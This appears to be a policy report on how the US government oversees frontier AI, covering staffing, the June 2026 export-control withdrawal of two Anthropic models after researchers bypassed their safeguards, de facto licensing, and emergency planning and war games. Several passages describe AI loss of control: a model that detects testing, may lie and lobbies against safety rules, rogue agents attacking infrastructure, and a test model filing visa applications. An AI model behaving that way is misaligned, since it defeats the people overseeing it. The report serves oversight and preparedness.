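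The administration is now recruiting again. Its Tech Force brings engineers and data scientists from technology companies into agencies to work on AI projects, and the June executive order directed the personnel office to expand the programme's cybersecurity hiring. NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to get technical staff sooner. These powers help with slow procedures and low salaries, but the America First Policy Institute identifies rules that can require recruits to sell shares as another obstacle. Much of a frontier researcher's wealth may be in their employer's stock.

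### Hiring, secondment and contracting

Agencies can hire specialists, borrow them from another employer (secondment) or pay a firm for their time. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Route | Speed | Cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Usually months, plus any security clearance | Cheapest for year-round work, but salary limits deter candidates | Lowest once recruits have sold the relevant shares |
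| Secondment | Weeks if clearance and terms are ready, otherwise months | The home employer may pay part of the salary | High if the expert will return to a company the agency is judging |
| Contracting | Days under an existing contract, often months for a new one | High daily rate, but little cost when idle | High if the firm also works for AI developers |

Hiring makes most sense for continuous work, such as testing new models. In an invented example where an employee costs $300,000 a year in total and a contractor charges $3,000 a day, the contractor is cheaper only if the agency needs fewer than 100 days of work a year. This comparison leaves out what the employee learns about the agency. A contractor takes much of that knowledge away when the job ends, perhaps to a competitor's project.

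The main federal law on secondment, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, covers universities, state governments and non-profit organisations but not ordinary companies, so agencies generally can't use it to borrow a researcher from a frontier developer. A criminal conflict-of-interest statute also generally bars federal employees, including people on secondment, from official work that would affect their own finances or those of their outside employer. An expert on leave from a developer could therefore help to secure a military network but shouldn't decide whether that developer's model is safe to buy. Contractors' staff mostly fall outside this statute, so agencies have to write similar limits into the contract.

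For extra staff in an emergency, NSPM-11 relies mainly on the AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of experts from outside government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* describes the plan as an implicit admission that the government can't permanently employ everyone it would need in a crisis. The order is weak, however, because it told the personnel office only to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve by 3 October, which officials could satisfy by holding a first meeting.

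LawAI proposed a reserve corps whose members would already have security clearances. It also recommended signing contracts in advance and making an inventory of the AI security experts each agency already employs. The inventory is cheap and could start immediately. Clearances take the longest, so a reserve corps that left them until an emergency would lose most of its value.

A reserve of 100 experts would also supply far fewer than 100 in a serious AI emergency. If 30 worked for the company at the centre of the emergency or a close competitor, conflict-of-interest rules might exclude them from the most important decisions. If half of the other 70 couldn't leave their jobs at short notice, 35 would remain. The number could be lower still, because developers, banks and cloud companies would want to keep their best security staff at work. Military reservists have a legal right to return to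 their civilian jobs after service. Members of an AI reserve would probably need a similar right, and a clear rule about when employers must release them for service.

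## Choosing the legal powers and the form of control

A reserve of experts could tell officials that a model is dangerous, but officials would still need some way to make its developer act. In June 2026 the US government used a law written to control exports to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and within hours nobody, including Americans, could use them.

### Six forms of control

The table runs from the lightest form of control to the heaviest, as each would work in the United States.

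| Form | Legal basis | Speed | Who can challenge it | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | None needed | Days or weeks | Nobody needs to, since companies can ignore it | Companies that don't sign |
| Industry self-regulation | Contracts between companies, within antitrust law | Months | Members, excluded rivals, antitrust authorities | Non-members, including most foreign developers |
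| Reporting duty | State law or a new federal statute | A year or more to pass, then days per report | Companies | Dangers the company has missed |
| Licensing | Almost certainly a new federal statute | Years to set up, then weeks or months per model | Applicants, perhaps users | Models that foreign developers release abroad, weights already published |
| Emergency order | Export, sanctions or defence-production law | Hours or days | The company, sometimes its customers | Whatever the borrowed law leaves out |
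| Government project | Money and powers from Congress | Years, unless it takes over existing companies | Owners of anything it seizes | Foreign projects |

Self-regulation can be strict if a statute backs it. Federal law requires American stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, a private body that can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises FINRA. AI companies have joint projects and an industry forum, but no body that can bar a member from the industry.

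A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments for models they use internally. A review tied to a product launch could miss the risks from internal use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies, and the law doesn't let the state stop a release.

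Federal officials could also use powers they already have. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) reviewed the laws that might help and roughly estimated how likely officials were to use each one. Using existing powers avoids the wait for a new statute, but Congress wrote them for other problems, so they can be too broad in one respect and too narrow in another, as the June case shows.

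### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of security partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

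On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff, from using two of its models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

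The government's supporters describe its action as a last resort. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Sacks also said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. It later tested eight of them on the exploit code and reported that all eight, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

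If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers almost nothing they could have gained from this bypass. The company had an interest in that result, but anyone with access to the eight models and the Amazon report could check it. The government's best defence is that officials had to decide before anyone had run such tests. A warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, was worth taking seriously. The warning could justify a pause of a few days while specialists checked it, but it is a weaker reason for a pause of 19 days.

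The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos again. The letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

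- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The company therefore got two released models back by accepting conditions on models it had not yet built.

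Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. The European Union had waited weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order also gave foreign competitors a selling point. Lawfare reported that the Chinese developer Z.AI released an open model the day after the order and promoted it as free of borders, and that a Japanese lab advertised frontier ability "without the risk of export controls".

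### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of this order as unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

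Export law covers technology as well as goods. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to France. The argument for the department is that Fable is powerful technology, so letting the engineer use it could be an export too.

The weak point is the word "release", because someone who uses Fable sends it a question and gets an answer but never sees its weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. This exclusion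 undermines the reply that foreigners could copy a model through distillation.

The letter's citations were also odd. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries that includes China and Russia, but that rule can hardly cover a civilian such as a nurse in Canada. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits better.

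Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which a model's answer might itself count as an export if it helped someone build a controlled tool for cyberattack. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are such tools. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if the company's filters didn't work. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted existing law covered it.

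The order looks legally weak for ordinary users and much stronger for Anthropic employees who handle the weights. No court has to settle the matter soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied instead of suing. One customer, a legal-technology company, sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the judge may have nothing left to decide.

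Export law also doesn't restrict Americans, a gap that matters more for national security than any of these arguments. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have obeyed the letter while Americans, including criminals, kept using Fable. The order worked as a general recall only because the company's identity checks were poor. It also couldn't have recalled a model whose weights were already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help with such models, but only at the right chokepoints.

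### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing without a statute

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the government asked it to limit the launch. On 26 June, the company released the model's three versions to around 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not one in which officials approved each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It told customers that it was accepting the restrictions as a short-term step to reach a broad release sooner. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary (Fortune, 2026).

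Conner, who works at the Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system in a Lawfare piece and a longer article for the center. In Conner's view, no single step created a licence, but together the steps gave the president control over the standards for a model, its early users and its release date without a law from Congress. Conner is particularly worried about favouritism. Under secret rules, officials could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election but not the other's.

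The two June cases support this argument in different ways. Anthropic faced a licence requirement under a statute that may not have extended that far, but the requirement came after the release and applied only to foreigners. OpenAI needed approval before its release and for each customer, which is much closer to what people usually mean by licensing. But officials cited no order, and the company could in theory have refused.

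Critics also cite the June executive order, which states that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing requirement. R Street, a free-market think tank, reads that clause as an explicit bar on licensing and calls the Fable directive the regime that the order ruled out. But the clause limits only what the section itself authorises, so officials keep the powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department may have violated the spirit of the order, but the clause did not make the directive illegal.

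The administration denies that it licenses models. A White House official told CNBC that it does not give approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The same report cites two people who said that the government had begun dictating who gets early access, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. The America First Policy Institute describes the framework more favourably, as standardising the head start that companies were already giving trusted defenders.

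Companies do not treat the framework as optional, though it may have begun that way. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone found a safety problem afterwards. Conner's description therefore fits the handful of companies at the frontier but not the whole industry, since American developers of open models are exempt and some makers of closed models may fall below the threshold. The clearest test would be for a leading company to launch a model against officials' wishes. If officials did nothing, that would show the system is voluntary, but no company has much reason to try this.

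Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. The disagreement is mostly about who should hold the power and under what rules. Anthropic similarly said, even on the day it lost its models, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

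### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the White House tried a lighter form of control. It unveiled an executive order and an industry accord on super intelligence, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. President Trump and the chief executives of several AI companies signed the accord. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Microsoft and Amazon did not, according to the technology news site The Next Web.

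Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that no court could enforce it. A company that breaks a moral promise can lose its reputation and perhaps the government's favour. Losing that favour is a real penalty after what happened in June, but it depends on how officials feel about the company, and it gives the public no way to hold either side to its word. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, which also matters because they own many of the data centres where other companies' models run.

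Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy but did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the defence under secretary who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; and Scott Kupor, whom Trump chose to run the federal personnel office.

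The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use work, and risks in "model control and accountability". The last category is the closest to the problem of models that escape from tests.

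*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies not to report incidents late, respond to them inadequately or avoid responsibility for them.

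The reporting system could fill one of the largest gaps in the American approach, since the government can't respond to an escape it doesn't know about. But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so the warning to companies carries no stated penalty. A useful system would specify which incidents companies must report, how many hours they have to do so, and what officials may do with a report. A company that doesn't know how officials may use a report might fear that an honest one would lead to another letter like the one in June. Anthropic has particular reason to hesitate, because it would be reporting to the official who argued that the Pentagon couldn't trust it.

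The task force does not appear to have published a reporting form, a rule or its risk study. With about ten weeks left, it still has time to produce all three.

### What better rules would contain

The June dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had agreed how to judge a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

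- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

Applying the scale to Fable would have shown where the two sides differed. Anthropic thought the bypass added almost nothing to what weaker models could do, while Sacks thought it could make a weapon work. This is a question of fact that a few specialists could have spent a weekend testing. The scale is a good example of what self-regulation can contribute, but the companies drafting it would also be judged by it, so a government testing body should confirm the scores in serious cases.

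Congress could give officials a narrow power to stop the release of an AI system and attach conditions to it. Conner wants any restriction to be temporary and subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly an override by Congress. Lawmakers have introduced at least two bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. A new statute would make the power easier to defend in court, because the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic importance.

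Free speech is a further constraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Film censorship law offers a model. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove the case, so that delay alone could not suppress the film.

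An AI version might let officials stop a release for 14 days on their own authority. To extend the stop, they would have to show a judge, in secret if necessary, that the model gave users a dangerous ability they couldn't get elsewhere. The time horizon of the best models grows by about 9 per cent in 14 days at the rate METR measured, so the company would lose little if officials were wrong. In the Fable case, the government would have had to produce its evidence by 26 June, the same day it began to relent.

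Blocking a model's release, for however long, only delays the spread of similar capabilities. Open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks in July, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. Blocking a closed model for longer than that would mainly hurt its developer, unless rivals had also slowed down. Chatham House also says that restrictions just before release don't slow development. A law that covered only public releases would also miss models that developers use internally.

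### The case for a government project

Some people think no set of rules for private companies will be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected it to be more like the Pentagon's relationship with large arms manufacturers than an outright seizure, with the leading labs agreeing to work together under government direction. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

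Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligent AI would matter more to military power than any existing weapon, so it makes little sense to leave it to companies that answer to investors and that foreign spies can easily penetrate. A government project would put the technology under a chain of command with legal authority and could impose the strictest security, which no company can manage alone. A single American project would not have to race against American companies, so it could use part of its lead over China to slow down and make a model safe before building the next one.

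The last point is the most attractive, because competition pushes developers to release early. Suppose two companies are a month apart and a foreign rival is eight months behind the leader. The leader can't spend more than a month on safety work without losing first place, but a merged project could spend six and still be ahead of the foreign rival. That depends on the rival really being that far behind, and on the project's leaders choosing to use the lead for safety work instead of keeping it.

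A government project would have to take over the companies' researchers, chips and models, because a new laboratory would be far behind by the time it opened. The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in July 1945, 34 months after General Leslie Groves took charge of it for the army in September 1942. If METR's trend continued for that long, and it may not, time horizons would grow nearly 700-fold.

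Taking control of companies by law is slow if they resist. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to seize them without Congress's approval. Even if Congress approved a seizure, the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. Voluntary contracts would avoid both problems, which is one reason Aschenbrenner's looser arrangement is more plausible than nationalisation.

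### Objections to a single project

**Concentrated power.** A president with the only frontier AI would have an advantage over Congress, the courts and every political opponent. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove an old safeguard by replacing the soldiers and officials whose help a leader now needs to seize power. Competition between companies is an imperfect check, but it at least lets customers, journalists and judges compare their models. The events of June strengthen this objection, because officials used a novel power against a company they were already fighting in court and did not publish their evidence.

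To guard against abuse of the project's models, Congress could appoint inspectors with their own access to them, require approval from more than one branch of government for certain uses, and keep the people who test a model independent of those who train it. It could also require detailed logs of what senior officials ask the system to do. These rules would have to be in place before the project had a model its leaders could gain from abusing, because they would have less reason to accept the rules afterwards.

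An American crash programme could speed up the race to AGI. China's leaders would take it as a sign that Washington considers AGI decisive, and they could respond with a programme of their own or with sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke hostile countermeasures. The project might then lose the spare months it was supposed to use for safety work. Secrecy wouldn't solve this, because thousands of researchers and millions of chips are hard to hide, and a half-hidden programme might frighten rivals more than an open one.

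A government project could lose talent because many leading researchers are not American citizens, and some would refuse to work for the military or at a secured site. The June order showed this risk on a small scale when it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from accessing the company's best models. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a rule could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A project might offer exceptions and high pay, but researchers who left could take what they knew to a competitor abroad.

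Dividing secrets among several badly guarded companies does not protect them, because a thief needs only one good model. In an invented example, five companies each have a 20 per cent chance of losing their model weights in a year, independently of each other. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent. A single project would do better even if spies concentrated on it and succeeded 40 per cent of the time. But a single project would hold every method and model, so a successful theft would probably be worth more to the thief, and heavy security might not prevent one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb despite the project's heavy security.

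A central project would concentrate power even if it worked perfectly, which makes this the hardest objection to answer. Much of the security benefit is available without a merger. Nevo's proposal for government-owned data centres would let the state guard the most dangerous models while several companies kept developing them. Combined with a reporting duty and a short-term, reviewable power to stop a release, it would cover most of the dangers officials can describe today. It would not stop American companies from racing each other, so the case for a central project would grow stronger if that race began causing serious accidents and the companies could not agree to slow down.

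## Planning for and rehearsing an AI emergency

An emergency plan settles questions in advance, such as who should use a law that lets officials stop a dangerous model. The law does little good if officials spend the first two days of an emergency working that out. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports that a common finding of RAND's AGI research is that governments have to develop tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

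### What a plan has to settle

Planners first need to agree on what would activate the plan. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended choosing these triggers, or "red-lines", in advance. A good trigger is something an official can check, such as a model copying itself to a computer outside its developer's control. "A company has built AGI" would be a bad trigger, because the emergency would be over before experts agreed on whether it was true.

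Sensitive triggers also produce false alarms. If officials run 200 tests a year and 2 per cent wrongly show a dangerous ability, they will get four false alarms. That is tolerable if each leads to a phone call and a second test, but not if each leads to the closure of a data centre. A plan therefore needs several triggers, with stronger evidence required for more disruptive action.

Wasil and colleagues want at least one government hotline for reporting AI emergencies, with staff who can recognise one, since an ordinary duty officer might not see why a strange test result matters. The emergency plan should also say what the person in charge and the deputy may each do without asking anyone else. They need a way to talk that does not rely on the networks under attack.

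Deciding what to shut down in an AI emergency is difficult. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND game about a worldwide attack by rogue AI agents. Players acting as the president's senior advisers wanted to unplug vulnerable infrastructure but did not know which systems to choose, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list includes food, finance and health care, which makes it far too broad to guide a shutdown. A usable list would name particular systems, their owners and what else would fail without them. Disconnecting a hospital, for example, might keep an intruder out but also prevent doctors from reading patients' records.

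Some players suggested building physical off switches into robots, vehicles and other connected machines. Players worried about security and civil rights. An attacker or an overreaching official could misuse a switch that works remotely. Many of the machines come from abroad, so the government would need foreign manufacturers to cooperate.

Officials would also have to inform the public, and the players disagreed about what to tell them. Some thought civilians might have to help by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Officials could at least draft messages in advance about which devices to switch off and when to expect more news. They would also need a way to prove that a message was genuine, since an AI system capable of such an attack could probably fake a president's voice.

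Planners tend to neglect the return to normal. Somebody must certify that a system is clean, restore it from a backup the attacker could not reach, and lift any restrictions. A plan could state what evidence is needed to lift a restriction and who reviews it, which might have shortened June's dispute over Anthropic's models. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy, which is a good reason to test backups as often as alarms.

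### Theft, misuse and loss of control

One plan cannot cover every AI emergency, because a sensible first step in one can be useless or harmful in another. Wasil and colleagues worked through three scenarios: a foreign state steals a model's weights, users bypass a public model's safeguards to make a biological weapon, and a developer loses control of its own system.

| | Theft | Misuse | Loss of control |
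|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Cut the outgoing connection and find out what has left | Block the accounts and close the gap in the safeguards | Isolate every machine the model can reach |
| Likely first witness | The company's security staff or a spy agency | The company, the police or a hospital | The company's researchers, or a stranger whose server it attacks |
| Who needs a warning | Networks the thief might attack | Police and health authorities | Cloud companies and owners of connected systems |
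| Tempting mistake | Switching off the company's own copy, which defenders may need | Waiting for proof of an attack | Asking the same model to investigate |

If someone steals a model, nothing the developer does to its own copy affects the stolen one. If someone misuses a model, the developer can cut off that user's access, but this won't stop anyone who already has the model's instructions. Switching off the developer's machines might end the emergency only if the developer has lost control of the model and the model has not copied itself elsewhere. Officials should isolate the machines without wiping them, so that investigators can study the model and its records. Players in the RAND game wanted to capture and study versions of the rogue model, and outside investigators of July's attack on Hugging Face relied on saved transcripts.

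Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario shows why the trigger is hard to spot. A company's previous generation of models had doubled or tripled the speed of its research, and the new one appears to raise it tenfold. The new model can tell when researchers are testing it. It seems helpful, but its evaluators do not think they could tell if it were lying. It wins staff over with useful discoveries and helps its allies argue against stricter safety rules. A few employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to call.

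Governments may not know in the first days what kind of emergency they face. In the first round of the RAND game, players learned only that somebody had attacked vehicles, robots, water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. They saw the attack as an act of war if China was responsible, and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. But if an AI agent was acting alone, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks, and the United States could hardly pursue both responses at once.

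The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. A plan could authorise the first two steps immediately and delay any action against a foreign state until investigators knew more.

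### Four proposals and four different leaders

Several groups have recommended ways to prepare, and they agree about much of the work. They differ most on who should run it.

Wasil and colleagues concentrate on detection. They propose regular government interviews with employees of frontier developers, as happens in nuclear security and aviation, and resident inspectors with privileged access, like those at nuclear plants. Both would give the alarmed employees in their scenario someone independent of the company's management to talk to. They also propose a new AI emergency unit to forecast dangerous abilities and alert the president's national security advisers, and regular drills to find weaknesses in the plan.

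CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends that the president's science office write a plan now for compulsory testing and information sharing, so that the government can change policy quickly if voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. Such a plan would have been useful in June 2026, when officials relied on export law partly because they had no better option ready. CNAS also recommends that AI companies help update CISA's response playbooks, that a formal review follow every serious incident, and that CAISI, the testing body in the Commerce Department, become the lead agency for AI risks.

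Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked for cheap measures that need little or no new law. Agencies could give companies more intelligence about threats, set up a secure line for whistleblowers, and fund research on how to disrupt rogue AI agents. CSET proposed that the Department of Homeland Security prepare for emergencies, arguing that an AI accident may spread from one sector to another and that the department already coordinates the agencies responsible for each.

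The fourth set of ideas came from a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists "no-regrets" steps, including war games, contingency plans and a channel through which companies could report incidents without fear of an unclear or punitive response. It also suggests a hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which the United States created after the September 2001 attacks to combine intelligence from separate agencies. The hub would bring together intelligence, planning and policy but would not direct AI development. The federation offers these as options, and the participants did not endorse them as a group.

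A new emergency unit, CAISI, Homeland Security or a new hub could lead the response to an AI emergency. CAISI understands models but has no experience of keeping hospitals running. Homeland Security has that experience, but staff losses at its cyber agency, CISA, have weakened it. A new body would need time to build relationships that existing agencies already have. Homeland Security looks like the best choice for handling the damage, provided that CAISI and NSA specialists join its team from the first hour and one named official can settle disputes between them.

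The White House chose the Director of National Intelligence instead, at least for policy. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that the Super Intelligence Force will work with six frontier developers to carry out the September accord. The task force does not appear to have published a plan for what happens after a company reports an incident.

### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

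Congress has given one group an explicit duty to prepare for AGI. Rounds proposed it in a Senate bill in July 2025 (*Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee*, 2025), and that December's defence law created it under the broader name Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, four under secretaries, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

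According to the text in AGORA, the committee must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than anything that exists, including AGI
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from new kinds of model to new chips
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop ways to defend against their use of it
- study how advanced AI would affect the Pentagon's networks and future commanders
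- propose limits that keep people in charge of decisions and able to override an AI system.

The law requires the committee to think and write, but not to plan for an emergency at an American developer or to rehearse anything. In June 2026 a member of the House offered an amendment that would fill this gap. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon to run exercises, plan how to work with developers and owners of computing clusters in a crisis, and look for gaps in the department's legal powers. The House Armed Services Committee separately proposed a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents within the department.

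The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether the steering committee, which was due by 1 April 2026, has met. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law does not require an announcement, so the committee may have met without one. They also worry that busy members will send subordinates, who could produce a report that satisfies Congress but postpones resolving the difficult disagreements.

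At least one senator has tried to prevent that. Senator Jim Banks requested a staff briefing within 60 days in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). The letter suggested that the committee study whether AI could improve itself fast enough to give one country a lasting lead, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre. All six of its suggested topics are about China or competition with it. A committee that followed the letter closely could do valuable work but have nothing to offer in an emergency that began in the United States.

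The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee then continues until 31 December but doesn't have to produce anything else. If METR's trend holds, the time horizon of the best models will grow about eightfold in those 11 months. Congress could ask for an updated report in the summer and a rehearsal in the autumn.

### What the exercises have found

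RAND has run the largest known series of games about AGI. In each two-hour game, 10 to 16 players act out a meeting of the National Security Council's most senior members, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. The players receive a briefing about a crisis, discuss what to recommend to the president, and then learn of a new development in the crisis. Girven, who works on the games, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in their first year or so, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

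| Scenario | Runs | First round | Second round or wider crisis | Main need players identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | An unexplained cyberattack kills 26 people | Rogue AI agents turn out to be responsible and are spreading worldwide | Finding out quickly who is behind an attack |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months | An American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support | Judging technical claims about AI |
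| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic | States and other groups race to obtain similar weapons | Spotting outbreaks early |

In the second round of Robot Insurgency, players in every run wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. They also asked for backups for finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to Beijing that officials would have set up before the crisis.

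Predd and colleagues report that players of Two Moonshots disagreed about priorities. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI development or hinder China's. Others worried more about the technology itself and were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Planning cannot remove that disagreement, but it can get officials to discuss it before they face a deadline.

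The ten runs of Viral Uplift involved 119 people. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that the players' highest priority was better biological surveillance, which would help against any pandemic, whether or not AI contributed to it.

In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and a Canadian think tank also held a full-day exercise with people from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* drew on it to recommend that governments act immediately on the hardest scenarios. On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought companies to the Pentagon for its second AI exercise, which dealt with cyber defence and gaps in policy, according to its *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.

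### How far a game counts as evidence

A game does not show how likely its scenario is. Robot Insurgency assumed from the start that rogue agents would spread across the world's networks, so players unsurprisingly asked for communications that did not depend on those networks.

The method also affects the results. RAND's notetakers listened for missing capabilities and plans, including ones that players only implied, so they were bound to find some. There were only four runs, and even if just 47 per cent of such groups would raise a given concern, it would come up in all four about one time in 20. Of the 50 players, only 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the same run. Most of the rest were analysts, many from RAND.

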